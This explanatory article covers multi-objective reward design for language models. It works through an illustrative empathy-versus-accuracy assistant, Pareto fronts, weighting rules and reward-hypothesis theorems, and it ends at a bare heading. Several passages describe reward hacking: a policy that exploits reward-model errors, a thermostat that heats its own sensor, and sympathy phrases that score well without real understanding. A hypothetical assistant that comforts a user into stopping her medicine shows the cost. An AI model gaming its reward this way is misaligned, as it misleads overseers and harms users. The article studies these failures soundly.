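# Encoding hard-to-measure values such as empathy into multi-objective AI reward functions

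## What does it mean to reward an AI system for several goals at once?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a system on several scores instead of one. Engineers use it when a system's goals conflict, such as when a reservoir has to generate power, irrigate fields and avoid flooding the valley. Instruments can measure power output and water levels, but there is no such instrument for empathy, so anyone who wants a system to pursue it must first find a number to stand in for it. Researchers are now trying this with the language models behind chatbots, whose replies can be kind or correct without being both.

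### Reward, policy and return

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. The rule that assigns the reward is the reward function. The system chooses its actions using a policy, a function that gives each available action a probability in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives 1 at every step where the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random. After much trial and error, it settles on roughly the policy of turning the heater on below 70°F and off above it, because that brings more reward.

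Turning on the heater in a very cold room earns nothing straight away, so the reward for one step is a poor guide. Training aims at the return, the total reward over a whole run, usually with a discount on later steps:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Most environments involve chance, so the precise target is the expected return, the average over all possible runs.

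This calculation accounts for the occupants' comfort only through the two-degree rule. If the sensor is right above the heater, training will produce a policy that earns a perfect return by keeping the sensor warm while the room stays cold.

### How language models learn from rewards

For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole reply. In the standard set-up, the run ends after one reply, so the return equals the reward for that reply and the discount has no effect. Longer conversations need the multi-step version.

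Reinforcement learning comes late in training such a model. The model is first pretrained to predict the next word over a huge body of text, after which it can continue a document but answers questions unreliably. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the method that OpenAI used from that point on, and later methods elaborate on it. The method begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good replies and the model learned to imitate them from some 13,000 prompts.

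The contractors then ranked four to nine replies to each prompt. The researchers used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which reply a contractor would prefer. It reads a prompt and a reply and outputs one number. In the last stage, the language model wrote replies to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and each update made high-scoring replies more likely.

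That last stage needs a brake. A reward model has seen only certain kinds of reply, and a policy that wanders far from them can hit on text that scores well and reads badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward. In its usual form the aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the reply, r the reward model's score, π the policy in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. E stands for the average over prompts and replies. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has drifted from another. It is zero when the two models would produce the same text with the same probabilities, and it grows quickly when the new model favours text that the old one would almost never have written. A large β holds the policy close to its starting point, while a small β leaves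 it freer to chase the score. Most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still carry this penalty in 2026, according to Lambert.

Some tasks need no reward model. In mathematics, for example, a program can compare the final answer with a reference and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

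*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method in which the model writes several replies to one prompt (64 in the original experiments) and each reply gets a score. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then updates the model to make above-average replies more likely and below-average replies less likely.

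### From one number to several

OpenAI's contractors were asked to favour replies that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but these criteria conflict when, for instance, a user asks for something dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues had them put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Whichever order the contractors followed, the reward model produced a single number, so nobody could tell from a middling score which goal the reply had failed to meet.

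*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a robot that has smashed a vase to show what is lost when several goals are combined into one score. If the owner asks why the robot did not swerve, a system with a single score can report only that swerving was worth 3.451 less. A system that scores each goal separately can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then dispute the decision, perhaps because the robot overestimates the risk to the dog or because a gentle bump would have been acceptable to save the vase.

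A vector reward has a separate number for each objective. With two objectives, each reward is a pair of numbers. The system adds up the rewards for each objective separately, so the return is also a pair, as is a policy's average return.

For example, a frightened user tells a support assistant that her prescribed medicine is making her worse and that she can safely stop it overnight. Stopping this medicine suddenly is in fact dangerous. The developers have trained four versions of the assistant and scored each one from 0 to 1 on both empathy (the understanding and concern a reply shows) and accuracy, across many conversations like this. The scores are illustrative.

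| Version | Empathy | Accuracy | Typical reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | Comforts her at length and mostly lets the belief stand |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | Comforts her and corrects the belief in part |
| C | 0.35 | 0.90 | Corrects the belief clearly, with little comfort |
| D | 0.30 | 0.55 | Is curt, and vague about the medicine |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. B dominates D because it scores higher on both objectives (0.60 to 0.30 and 0.60 to 0.55). C also dominates D (0.35 to 0.30 and 0.90 to 0.55). A does not dominate D, because it scores much higher on empathy but lower on accuracy. A single dominating policy is enough to rule out D, however developers weigh the two goals, as long as they want more of both.

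None of the other three versions dominates another. Moving from A to B gains accuracy and loses empathy, and moving from B to C does the same. A, B and C therefore form the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another.

With a single reward, either one of any two policies is better or they tie. Vector rewards give only a partial order. They rule out D but leave A, B and C unranked, and Hayes and colleagues stress that no best policy exists here until someone adds information about priorities. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the people concerned can say beforehand how they would trade one goal for another, the system can learn the one policy that suits them. Otherwise, it can learn a set of policies, and they can choose one after seeing the options.

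### Two scores of different kinds

The table gives empathy and accuracy scores in the same format, to two decimal places, which makes the empathy scores look more reliable than they are. To score accuracy, an assessor can check a statement about a medicine against the official guidance and mark it right or wrong. Checking free text is harder than checking arithmetic, because a person or program has to pick out the claims and match them to the guidance, but two assessors who disagree can go back to the same document.

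There is no such document for empathy. Lambert gives two model replies to a person panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one tells the person to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges the stress first, then suggests one quick run-through and some rest. The practical advice is nearly the same, so a fact check would hardly separate the two. Most readers would call the second more empathetic, but no one could look up how much more.

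An empathy score is thus a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the intended value. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one such proxy. Another language model played a user in conversation and reported how that user felt on a scale up to 100, and the final score became the reward. They call these scores "verifiable emotion rewards", meaning that each score follows from reasoning steps a researcher can inspect. The term does not imply that anyone checked the scores against a real person's feelings during training, and the paper describes them as proxies for the simulated user's satisfaction.

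Accuracy also becomes a proxy when it stands for something larger, so the two kinds of score are less distinct than the example suggests. Ouyang and colleagues wanted honest models, meaning models whose statements match what they "believe". They had no way to read off beliefs, so they measured whether the statements were true, and they conceded that their two tests captured only a small part even of that. Still, truthfulness can be checked against facts. In the table, D is excluded partly because C leads it by 0.05 in empathy, a gap that a slightly different judge could erase. B's lead over D in accuracy is just as small, but the developers can recheck it.

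### What happens when a proxy becomes the target

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A number that tracks what you care about quite well can stop tracking it when somebody tries to raise the number.

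Training a policy on a reward optimizes it very thoroughly to raise the reward score. According to Lambert, the reward model's score usually climbs throughout the run, while real quality, as judged by people or independent tests, improves for a time, peaks and then falls. A proxy can therefore be useful up to a point, but its score doesn't show where that point is.

The simplest account of why this happens fits on one line. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as

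M = G + ξ

with M the measure, G the true goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. Whoever picks the option with the highest M picks partly for a high G and partly for a large error in its favour. How bad that is depends on the errors. If they follow the familiar bell curve, the damage is slight. If enormous errors are rare but common enough (technically, if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the relation reverses at the top: among the best-scoring options, a higher score goes with a worse result. For an empathy score this suggests that good agreement with human raters on ordinary replies is weak reassurance. A few strange replies with absurdly high scores could do more harm, since training will tend to find them.

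A proxy can fail even without unusually large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which yields tall players who are better than average but worse than those a proper trial would have found. Selecting more strongly for a proxy may also lead outside the range in which it was linked to the goal.

The proxy can also reward a side effect of the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers tend to be both good and long. A reward model could then learn to reward length, and a policy trained on it would write longer answers that are no better. Phrases of sympathy may well be a similar side effect of empathy. People who have understood someone's trouble often say how hard it sounds, but it is much easier to say this than to understand the trouble.

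### Two meanings of "encoding empathy"

So far, empathy has meant a property of an AI's replies. The reward goes up when the text shows understanding and concern, so training makes such text more common. Wang and colleagues use the word this way, as do most people trying to make chatbots more caring.

An older and smaller line of research uses "empathy" to mean including another's welfare in what the agent maximises. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) built an agent that estimates how good a situation is for a neighbour by imagining itself in the neighbour's place. It then acts on a weighted average of its own prospects and the neighbour's. A "selfishness" setting fixes the weights, ranging from 1, where the agent ignores the neighbour, to 0, where it considers only the neighbour. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes a similar range from selfish to selfless.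 This approach also has a measurement problem, because the agent needs to estimate how others are faring, and *Be Considerate* uses a proxy for that as well.

An agent of the second type could show consideration by staying out of the way, without ever saying anything kind. A chatbot of the first type may say only kind things even though its objective has no term for what happens to the user. Version A of the support assistant has the best empathy score in the table, but it gave a comforting reply that let the user stop her medicine suddenly. If its objective had included her welfare, the danger of stopping that way would have counted against the reply.

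## How do Pareto and weighting methods choose between competing goals?

Comparing scores goal by goal rules out only version D of the support assistant. To choose between A (empathy 0.90, accuracy 0.40), B (0.60 on both) and C (0.35, 0.90), the developers need a scalarisation, a rule that turns each pair of scores into one number. Commonly used rules give different results for these three versions, partly because they reflect different priorities and partly because of the arbitrary units in which the scores were recorded.

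### Weighted sums

Weighted sums are by far the most popular rule for problems of this kind, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning when the planner is unsure how the world works. The developers pick a trade-off weight w between 0 and 1 for empathy, leave 1 − w for accuracy, and compute

w × empathy + (1 − w) × accuracy

A's weighted total is 0.40 + 0.50w, and C's is 0.90 − 0.55w. B's is 0.60 at every weight because its two scores are equal. C leads when w is 0. As w rises, C's total falls and A's rises until both equal 0.638 at a weight of about 0.476. The leading total is lowest at this point but still above B's 0.60, so no weight selects B.

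No choice of weights selects B because, on a plot with empathy on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, B lies below the straight line from C to A. At an empathy of 0.60, the line is at an accuracy of 0.673, which is 0.073 above B. Maximising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight ruler in from the top right corner, at an angle set by the weights, and taking the first point it touches. At every angle, the ruler reaches A or C before B. This has little to do with B being a poor compromise. If B's accuracy were 0.68, some weights would select it.

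The dent makes the weights hard to tune. Suppose the developers start with C, find it cold, and raise the empathy weight from 0.1 to 0.2, then to 0.4. Each training run produces C again. Somewhere between 0.47 and 0.48, the result switches to A, with empathy up from 0.35 to 0.90 and accuracy down from 0.90 to 0.40. Hayes and colleagues warn of this problem using the example of a power plant, where doubling the reward for output may not double the output. They call the usual routine of adjusting weights until the behaviour looks acceptable "semi-blind", because the engineers see only the policies that their guesses produced.

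Hayes and colleagues define the convex hull as the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. Of the three versions in the example, the convex hull contains A and C, while the Pareto front also contains B. A coverage set contains at least one best policy for every scalarisation that the people concerned might want. If they will only ever want weighted sums, A and C are enough, and the pair is called a convex coverage set. If they might want any rule under which a higher score never hurts, the developers have to keep B too.

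Weighted sums suit goals that people would trade against each other at a fixed rate. They fit less well when the value of a gain depends on the level already reached. Under a weighted sum, a 0.10 loss in accuracy lowers the total score by the same amount whether accuracy starts at 0.90 or 0.40, and few people would accept that in an assistant that discusses medicines.

The claim that weighted sums miss B has an important exception. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can find every weakly Pareto-optimal policy (one that no other policy beats on every goal at once) if policies may act at random. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin at the start of each conversation to decide whether to behave like A or C. Its average scores are then 0.625 for empathy and 0.65 for accuracy, both higher than B's. Any mix that uses A between roughly 45% and 60% of the time also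 does at least as well as B on both goals. If such random mixing is allowed and only average scores count, B is no longer on the Pareto front, and weighted sums do not need to find it.

Even then, the developers can't use the weight to choose a mix. At a weight of 0.476, every mix of A and C scores 0.638, and at any other weight one of the two pure versions scores highest. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of linear weighting, which can leave the target ambiguous at one weight and make the solution change abruptly when the weight changes slightly.

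### Distance from an ideal, floors and strict priorities

Developers can also measure how far each version falls short of an ideal point, which combines the best score on each goal. Here the ideal point is 0.90 for empathy (from A) and 0.90 for accuracy (from C), although no single version has both. Under the Chebyshev rule (also spelled Tchebycheff), developers choose the version whose largest shortfall is smallest. A's largest shortfall is 0.50, on accuracy, and C's is 0.55, on empathy. B falls only 0.30 short on each goal, so they choose B.

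The Chebyshev rule counts only each version's largest gap. Adding the gaps instead is equivalent to using a weighted sum, and it puts A first, with a total of 0.50 against 0.55 for C and 0.60 for B. The Chebyshev rule can also carry weights, each multiplying the gap on its goal. It selects C when the empathy weight is below about 0.35, A when it is above 0.625, and B in between, so the developers can select any of the three versions by changing that weight.

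Both ideal scores are 0.90, so here the rule ranks the versions by their worse score. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* connects choosing between goals to planning with several models of the world, because a planner who prepares for the worst model uses the same worst-case rule. The rule's weakness is that it needs the ideal point, which Kubo and colleagues note is generally unknown in large problems. The developers therefore have to estimate it from data, and an error in the estimate shifts every gap.

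Many people would state their priorities for a medical assistant as a floor, such as requiring an accuracy of at least 0.60 and then choosing the most empathetic version that passes. A fails, B and C pass, and B is chosen because it scores 0.60 on empathy and C scores 0.35. But B passes so narrowly that raising the floor to 0.61 would change the choice to C, lowering empathy by 0.25. A floor on empathy would be just as sensitive to small changes, and the scores that determine which versions pass would be much less certain.

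Lexicographic order is stricter still. It ranks options by the first goal and uses the next goal only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. C wins if accuracy comes first, and A wins if empathy does. Exact ties are rare among scores with several decimals, so the lower-ranked goal rarely matters. Hayes and colleagues describe a softer form with slack, which permits a set loss on the first goal to gain on the next. If accuracy comes first and the slack is 0.30 from the best score, B and C stay in and B wins. With a slack of 0.50, A also stays in and wins.

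Floors are harder to use when a task has several steps and involves chance. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested an agent on a small problem where it had to save time while keeping the first goal above a threshold. The agent discarded actions whose average value fell below the threshold, and it settled on a policy that another available policy dominated. Each comparison looked sensible in isolation, but the average over all runs also depends on what the agent would do in situations it isn't currently in.

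### Diminishing returns

A concave utility function gives less credit for each further gain on a goal. One example assigns each score x the value −exp(−kx) and adds the values for the two goals. The positive number k controls how quickly further gains lose value. The slope, k × exp(−kx), is the value per unit of a small gain at x, and it shrinks as x grows.

For example, Version A scores 0.40 on accuracy and 0.90 on empathy, so a small gain in accuracy is worth exp(0.5k) times as much as the same gain in empathy. That factor is 1.65 when k is 1 and about 12 when k is 5. The totals for the three versions, and the plain product of each version's scores, are as follows.

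| Version | Total with k = 1 | Total with k = 5 | Product of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.077 | −0.146 | 0.360 |
| B | −1.098 | −0.100 | 0.360 |
| C | −1.111 | −0.185 | 0.315 |

Higher totals are better, so A wins with k at 1 and B wins with k at 5. The switch comes at about 1.64.

If k stays at 1 but both scores are reported on a scale from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, the effect is the same as setting k to 5, and B wins. If only the empathy scale changes to 0–5, the totals become −0.681 for A, −0.599 for B and −0.580 for C, and C wins. The same formula can therefore select any of the three versions, depending only on the units.

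Stretching the empathy scale makes empathy count for more in a weighted sum. Under this concave rule it had the opposite effect, because every version appeared to have plenty of empathy and the choice came down to accuracy. Accuracy has a fairly natural unit, such as the share of checkable statements that are correct, but there is no agreed unit for empathy. A team that replaces its rating form could therefore change which assistant it releases without realizing it.

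Multiplying the scores avoids the problem of units, because stretching the empathy scale fivefold multiplies every product by five and doesn't change the ranking. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) uses this form under the name Nash social welfare. But the product depends on where zero is set. A and B tie on their original scores, but adding 0.10 to every empathy score makes B win by 0.42 to 0.40, while subtracting 0.10 makes A win by 0.32 to 0.30. Someone would therefore have to define what a reply with exactly no empathy looks like and justify that definition.

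The exponential rule is closely related to the distance rule. Kubo and colleagues use a smooth version of the Chebyshev rule,

u = −τ log Σ exp(weight × (ideal − score) / τ)

where Σ adds over the goals and τ is a positive smoothing number. As τ shrinks towards zero, the largest gap swamps the others and the ordinary Chebyshev rule returns. With equal weights and equal ideal scores, the formula ranks the versions exactly as the sum of −exp(−kx) does, with k equal to 1/(2τ). Choosing a τ of 0.1 therefore means choosing a k of 5, so the smoothing number carries the same hidden decision about units.

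The best policy under a concave rule can lie in a dent in the Pareto front that weighted sums can't reach, but training still has to find that policy. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explored two concave rules, one based on exponentials and one on products, inside a widely used training algorithm, and describes them as promising in theory but troublesome in practice. One attempted fix replaced estimated returns with observed ones, but this added more noise than the algorithm's limit on the size of each update could control. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems for agents that take priorities as an input, found the smooth Chebyshev rule more robust to dents than weighted sums, though the rule still had difficulty when the front also had breaks.

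### The average conversation and the single conversation

The coin-tossing assistant did better than B on both averages. Whether it is better for anyone depends on when the developers apply the utility function. They can average the scores first and judge the average, or judge each conversation first and average the verdicts:

utility of the average = u(E[R])

average utility = E[u(R)]

Here R is the pair of scores from one run, E is the average over runs, and u is the utility function. The utility of the average, u(E[R]), is called scalarised expected returns, and the average utility, E[u(R)], is called expected scalarised returns. The two are always equal if u is a weighted sum, which is one reason people who use only weighted sums seldom encounter the distinction. If u is concave, the utility of the average is at least as high as the average utility, and often higher.

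Let the utility u be the worse of the two scores, and suppose that every conversation scores exactly its version's average. A coin toss between A and C gives average scores of 0.625 and 0.65, so the utility of the averages is 0.625, higher than B's 0.60. (The best mix uses A about 52% of the time and brings both averages to 0.638, which is also the value at which the weighted sums of A and C were equal.) But each conversation uses either A, whose worse score is 0.40, or C, whose worse score is 0.35, so the average utility is only 0.375, compared with 0.60 in every conversation with B.

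Kim and colleagues built a two-step example with the same structure, using the product of the scores as the measure of utility. Either extreme action yields 9, and the middle action yields 16. Choosing each extreme half the time gives average scores whose product is 25, although any single run still yields 9. Maximizing a weighted sum selects an extreme, maximizing the utility of the average scores selects the mix of extremes, and maximizing the average utility selects the middle action.

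The right order depends on who is affected by the result. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, contrast a company that processes large numbers of video files a day with a patient who undergoes a treatment once. The company cares about average power use and average delay, but the patient can't average out a bad outcome over repeated treatments. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, use commuters as an example. One has a monthly travel budget and needs to be punctual at least 75% of the time, so the monthly average matters. Another can't be late on any day and has to judge each trip separately.

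The frightened user who wants to stop her medicine is in the patient's position. She has only this one conversation, so if the coin selects A, a correct but cold answer from C to someone else does not help her. Average utility is the relevant measure for her, and it favours B by a wide margin. A company that tracks monthly averages of empathy and accuracy would see the coin toss as an improvement on both measures. Hayes and colleagues make a similar point about random policies in medicine, where patients would probably object if chance decided which drug they received.

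Sometimes a single order of averaging is not enough. Mertens and colleagues imagine three workers who share three tasks involving toxic substances. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus some noise. The most toxic task has a toxicity of 70, so the most skilled worker, with a skill of 0.75, would receive 17.5 a day from it. The next most skilled, at 0.60, would receive 28. In their model, harm rises steeply at a dose of around 25 for a single day and around 400 for a month. To limit daily harm, the most skilled worker should always do the most toxic task. But that worker would receive 525 over 30 days, so limiting monthly harm requires rotating the task.

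The same paper argues that current methods handle one timescale at a time, while a responsible employer would have to watch all of them. Conversations plausibly affect people on several timescales too. One dismissive reply can do harm at a bad moment, the balance of the whole conversation also matters, and someone who returns every day for months may be affected by a pattern that isn't visible in any single conversation.

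Kim and colleagues offer a partial answer with the objective G(E[F(R)]), which applies utility both before and after averaging. F converts the scores of each run into one or more utilities, E averages each utility over runs, and G combines the averages. If G is concave, a gain on the utility with the lowest average counts for more. The objective reduces to the utility of the average scores when F leaves the scores unchanged, and to average utility when G is a plain sum. The objective covers single runs and the average over many runs, but it has no separate term for individual steps.

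### Learning one policy, a set, or one with a dial

So far we have assumed that the three versions already exist. In practice, a training algorithm has to produce either a single policy, if people have stated their priorities beforehand, or a coverage set of policies for them to choose from.

Learning a single policy for a weighted sum is ordinary reinforcement learning, because the weights turn each step's vector reward into one number and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. Choosing from a set of policies can lead people to revise their goals and start again. Hayes and colleagues imagine a city that inspects the policies for a traffic system and discovers high pollution around a school. The city then splits its pollution goal in two, one for the whole city and one for sensitive places.

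The simplest way to obtain a set of solutions is to train repeatedly with different weights, a method called an outer loop. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem where an agent steers a submarine. Treasures farther away are worth more, but every step subtracts a point, and the front in their version is concave throughout. They tested both weighted sums and the Chebyshev rule, training with 11 weight settings for 400,000 steps each and repeating the experiment ten times. Both methods often lost solutions found earlier in training, and both favoured certain regions of the front. A third goal would have raised the number of settings to more than 60.

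Pareto Q-learning is an inner-loop method that builds the whole set in a single run. For every action in every situation, it stores all the return vectors that no other vector dominates. It learned the submarine problem much faster than these runs did. But it needs a table with an entry for each situation and action, so it uses a lot of memory even in small worlds, and no such table could cover everything a user might type.

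All the methods ended with similar hypervolume, the usual measure of a set's quality. Hypervolume is the area (or volume, with more than two goals) of all the score combinations that at least one policy in the set matches or beats, measured from a reference point. With the reference at zero on both goals, A, B and C together cover 0.585. Removing B, the only balanced policy, leaves 0.535, over 90% of the original hypervolume. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) point out in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that hypervolume also depends on units, so goals with larger numbers dominate it unless someone rescales the scores.

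A more recent approach trains one policy that takes the weights as an input, so the developers or the user could ask for more comfort or more plain fact without any retraining. Kubo and colleagues proved that under the smooth Chebyshev rule, each setting of the weights leads to exactly one pair of average scores, and a small change in the weights changes those scores only slightly. The proof covers problems small enough to write out as a table, with policies that may act at random. When they tried 100 settings of the weights on a problem with four situations and two actions, weighted sums found only the corners of the front, while their method covered the stretches between them.

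They then scaled the method up with neural networks and compared six methods on eight benchmark tasks. Theirs had the best average rank on hypervolume, which measures how well a method covers the front, at 1.75 against 4.25 for weighted sums. On expected utility, which averages the benefit over a range of possible weights, the lead was much smaller, at 3.12 against 3.88. The margins of error overlapped, so it is less clear that the method would serve people with randomly drawn priorities much better. The proof of smoothness doesn't extend to the neural networks.

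All of these results come from training and testing in the same environment. Teoh and colleagues varied the environments and found that leading algorithms performed poorly. An assistant talks to people its developers never anticipated, so a weighting of goals that works well in testing may work differently in use.

### Keeping score after training

Non-linear utilities create a practical problem that researchers overlooked until recently. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a choice as the reward now plus the value of what follows. The agent can ignore rewards it has already collected, because they add the same amount to its total whatever it does next. But if the utility is, for example, the lower of the totals for two goals, the best choice depends on those past rewards, so an agent that has collected plenty for one goal should now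 turn to the other.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give a two-step example in which an agent does better by remembering its earlier reward. In the first step, the agent randomly receives either (4, 0) or (0, 4). In the second, it chooses between those same two rewards. Utility is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that remembers its first reward picks the opposite one and always ends with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. An agent without that memory picks the same reward again half the time, which gives a utility of 0, so it averages 2.

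The standard remedy is to add the running total of rewards to what the agent observes. Vamplew and Foale point out that the agent then needs those rewards for as long as it operates, even after it has stopped learning. A conventional agent doesn't need its reward function after training, but if the sensors that measure this agent's rewards are missing or broken, it can't determine which action its policy recommends.

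A learned reward model could supply estimates instead, but switching to them after training can fail badly. In an extended version of the example, the agent can also take a safe route that always gives (3, 3). If true rewards are available, the gamble is still better because it leads to 4. But a reward model trained on the gamble predicts the average outcome, (2, 2), regardless of the actual result. The agent then reaches the second step with a total it never saw in training and chooses no better than at random, for an average of 2. If it had trained with the reward model's estimates from the start, it would have learned to take the safe route and get 3. Vamplew and Foale recommend training with the estimates whenever true rewards will be unavailable later.

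Some tasks don't have this problem. If a task involves no randomness, the agent's situation may already reveal its total, and if all reward arrives at the end, there is no running total to keep. The second exception covers a language model that writes one reply and receives one score, but not an assistant that receives separate empathy and accuracy scores for each turn of a long conversation.

A program could perhaps check the accuracy of each claim against official guidance during the conversation. If the empathy scores came from human raters, someone would have to rate each turn of every live conversation before the assistant wrote the next one, which would be slow, expensive and intrusive. A reward model is the realistic substitute, but its errors would then affect the assistant in use as well as in training. If it overrated a few stock phrases of sympathy at the start, the assistant would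 treat the user as comforted and move on to the bare facts.

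## Can values such as empathy and honesty be put on one scale?

Any rule the developers use to choose between A, B and C produces a ranking, and usually one total for each version. Some researchers see no loss in this because they think a single number can express any goal. Others think some choices between values have no correct ranking, however carefully developers set the weights.

### The case for a single reward

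The optimistic view is usually stated as the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one reward signal. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and claimed that intelligence, including language and social skill, could arise this way. They imagined an agent that earns 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, and eventually run a pebble company. They also held that one reward can represent a weighted combination of conflicting goals, and that methods built for several objectives only solve special cases.

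Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reverse that last point. A single reward is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles vectors also handles single rewards, but not the other way round. They accept that one reward could produce learning and imitation. They object that weighted sums miss some good compromises, such as version B, and that an agent that receives only a total cannot adapt when priorities change. An agent that has learned about each goal separately can adapt almost at once. They also find the pebble collector alarming. It closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a machine built to make paperclips consumes every resource it can reach.

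Vamplew and colleagues base part of their case on biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals pursue food, water and company as separate ends, and several distinct signals regulate even their salt intake. Vamplew and colleagues allow that one brain region may hold something like a common currency for value, but the value of food or drink in that currency changes with hunger and thirst.

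This evidence could also support Silver and his co-authors, because evolution had one objective and produced creatures with many. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent trained on one reward might develop several internal ones, but they argue that designing them explicitly is more practical. That is a sensible engineering argument, but it does not show that a single numerical reward must fail.

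### What the theorems require

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when Sutton's hypothesis holds. They start from preferences instead of numbers. A history is a sequence of observations and actions, such as one conversation, and a goal is a set of preferences between lotteries over histories. A single reward can represent those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

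- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, one is better or the two are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same third option into both lotteries, with the same probability, leaves the preference between them unchanged.
- **Continuity.** If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mix of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
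- **Temporal indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink the preference between them by a factor that depends on the step, but cannot reverse it or create a new one.

The first four conditions come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they are enough to give each whole history a number. The fifth allows that number to break up into rewards for single steps:

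u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here t is a step, h is the history that follows it, u is the utility, r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is the discount on everything after it.

Several rules that looked reasonable for the support assistant violate these conditions. For example, with a floor of 0.60 on average accuracy, B ranks above A. If each is mixed half and half with C, both mixtures meet the floor, and the one containing A ranks higher because its empathy is 0.625, compared with 0.475 for the other. This reversal violates independence.

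Lexicographic order violates continuity. If accuracy comes first, C is better than B and B is better than A, so continuity requires some mix of C and A to be exactly as good as B. When C is used 40% of the time, the mix matches B's accuracy of 0.60 and has higher empathy, at 0.68, so it ranks above B. With any less of C, accuracy drops below 0.60 and B ranks higher, so no mix ties with B.

A defender of the single reward can conclude from the theorem that floors and strict priorities are incoherent goals, while a critic can conclude that the five conditions are too strict. The theorem doesn't settle which is right, and Bowling and colleagues present it as neither a confirmation nor a refutation of Sutton. In practice, a developer who insists on a floor can use the theorem to identify which principle the floor violates.

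Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, considered rules that rank all policies by their average return on each goal. They asked the narrower question of when one Markovian reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, can reproduce the whole ranking. They proved that this is possible only if a weighted sum of those returns would give the same ranking. Lexicographic orders, floors and judging a policy by its worst score all fail this test, except in degenerate cases, such as when one goal always has the lowest score.

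The result extends the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about groups of people. Harsanyi showed that if a group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever each member expects the same utility from both, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate replace the members with goals.

Skalse and Abate's result applies only when the reward must rank every policy correctly, not just put the right one first. For any fixed policy that doesn't act at random, a reward of 1 for each action that matches the policy and 0 for any other makes that policy the best. But developers can't write that reward until they have the policy they want. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter test because training in complex settings rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the imperfect ones matters.

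Their rules also take only average scores as input. The theorem therefore does not cover a reward equal to the lower of the empathy and accuracy scores in each conversation, because the average of that reward cannot be calculated from average empathy and average accuracy. Such a reward is a single number but not a weighted sum, and it is simple to write down for a language model that receives one score for one reply. The theorem therefore does not limit chatbots to weighted sums.

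Neither result shows whether human values provide a complete ranking. Bowling and colleagues list completeness as a condition, and Skalse and Abate include it in their definition of a task.

### Two replies, neither of them better

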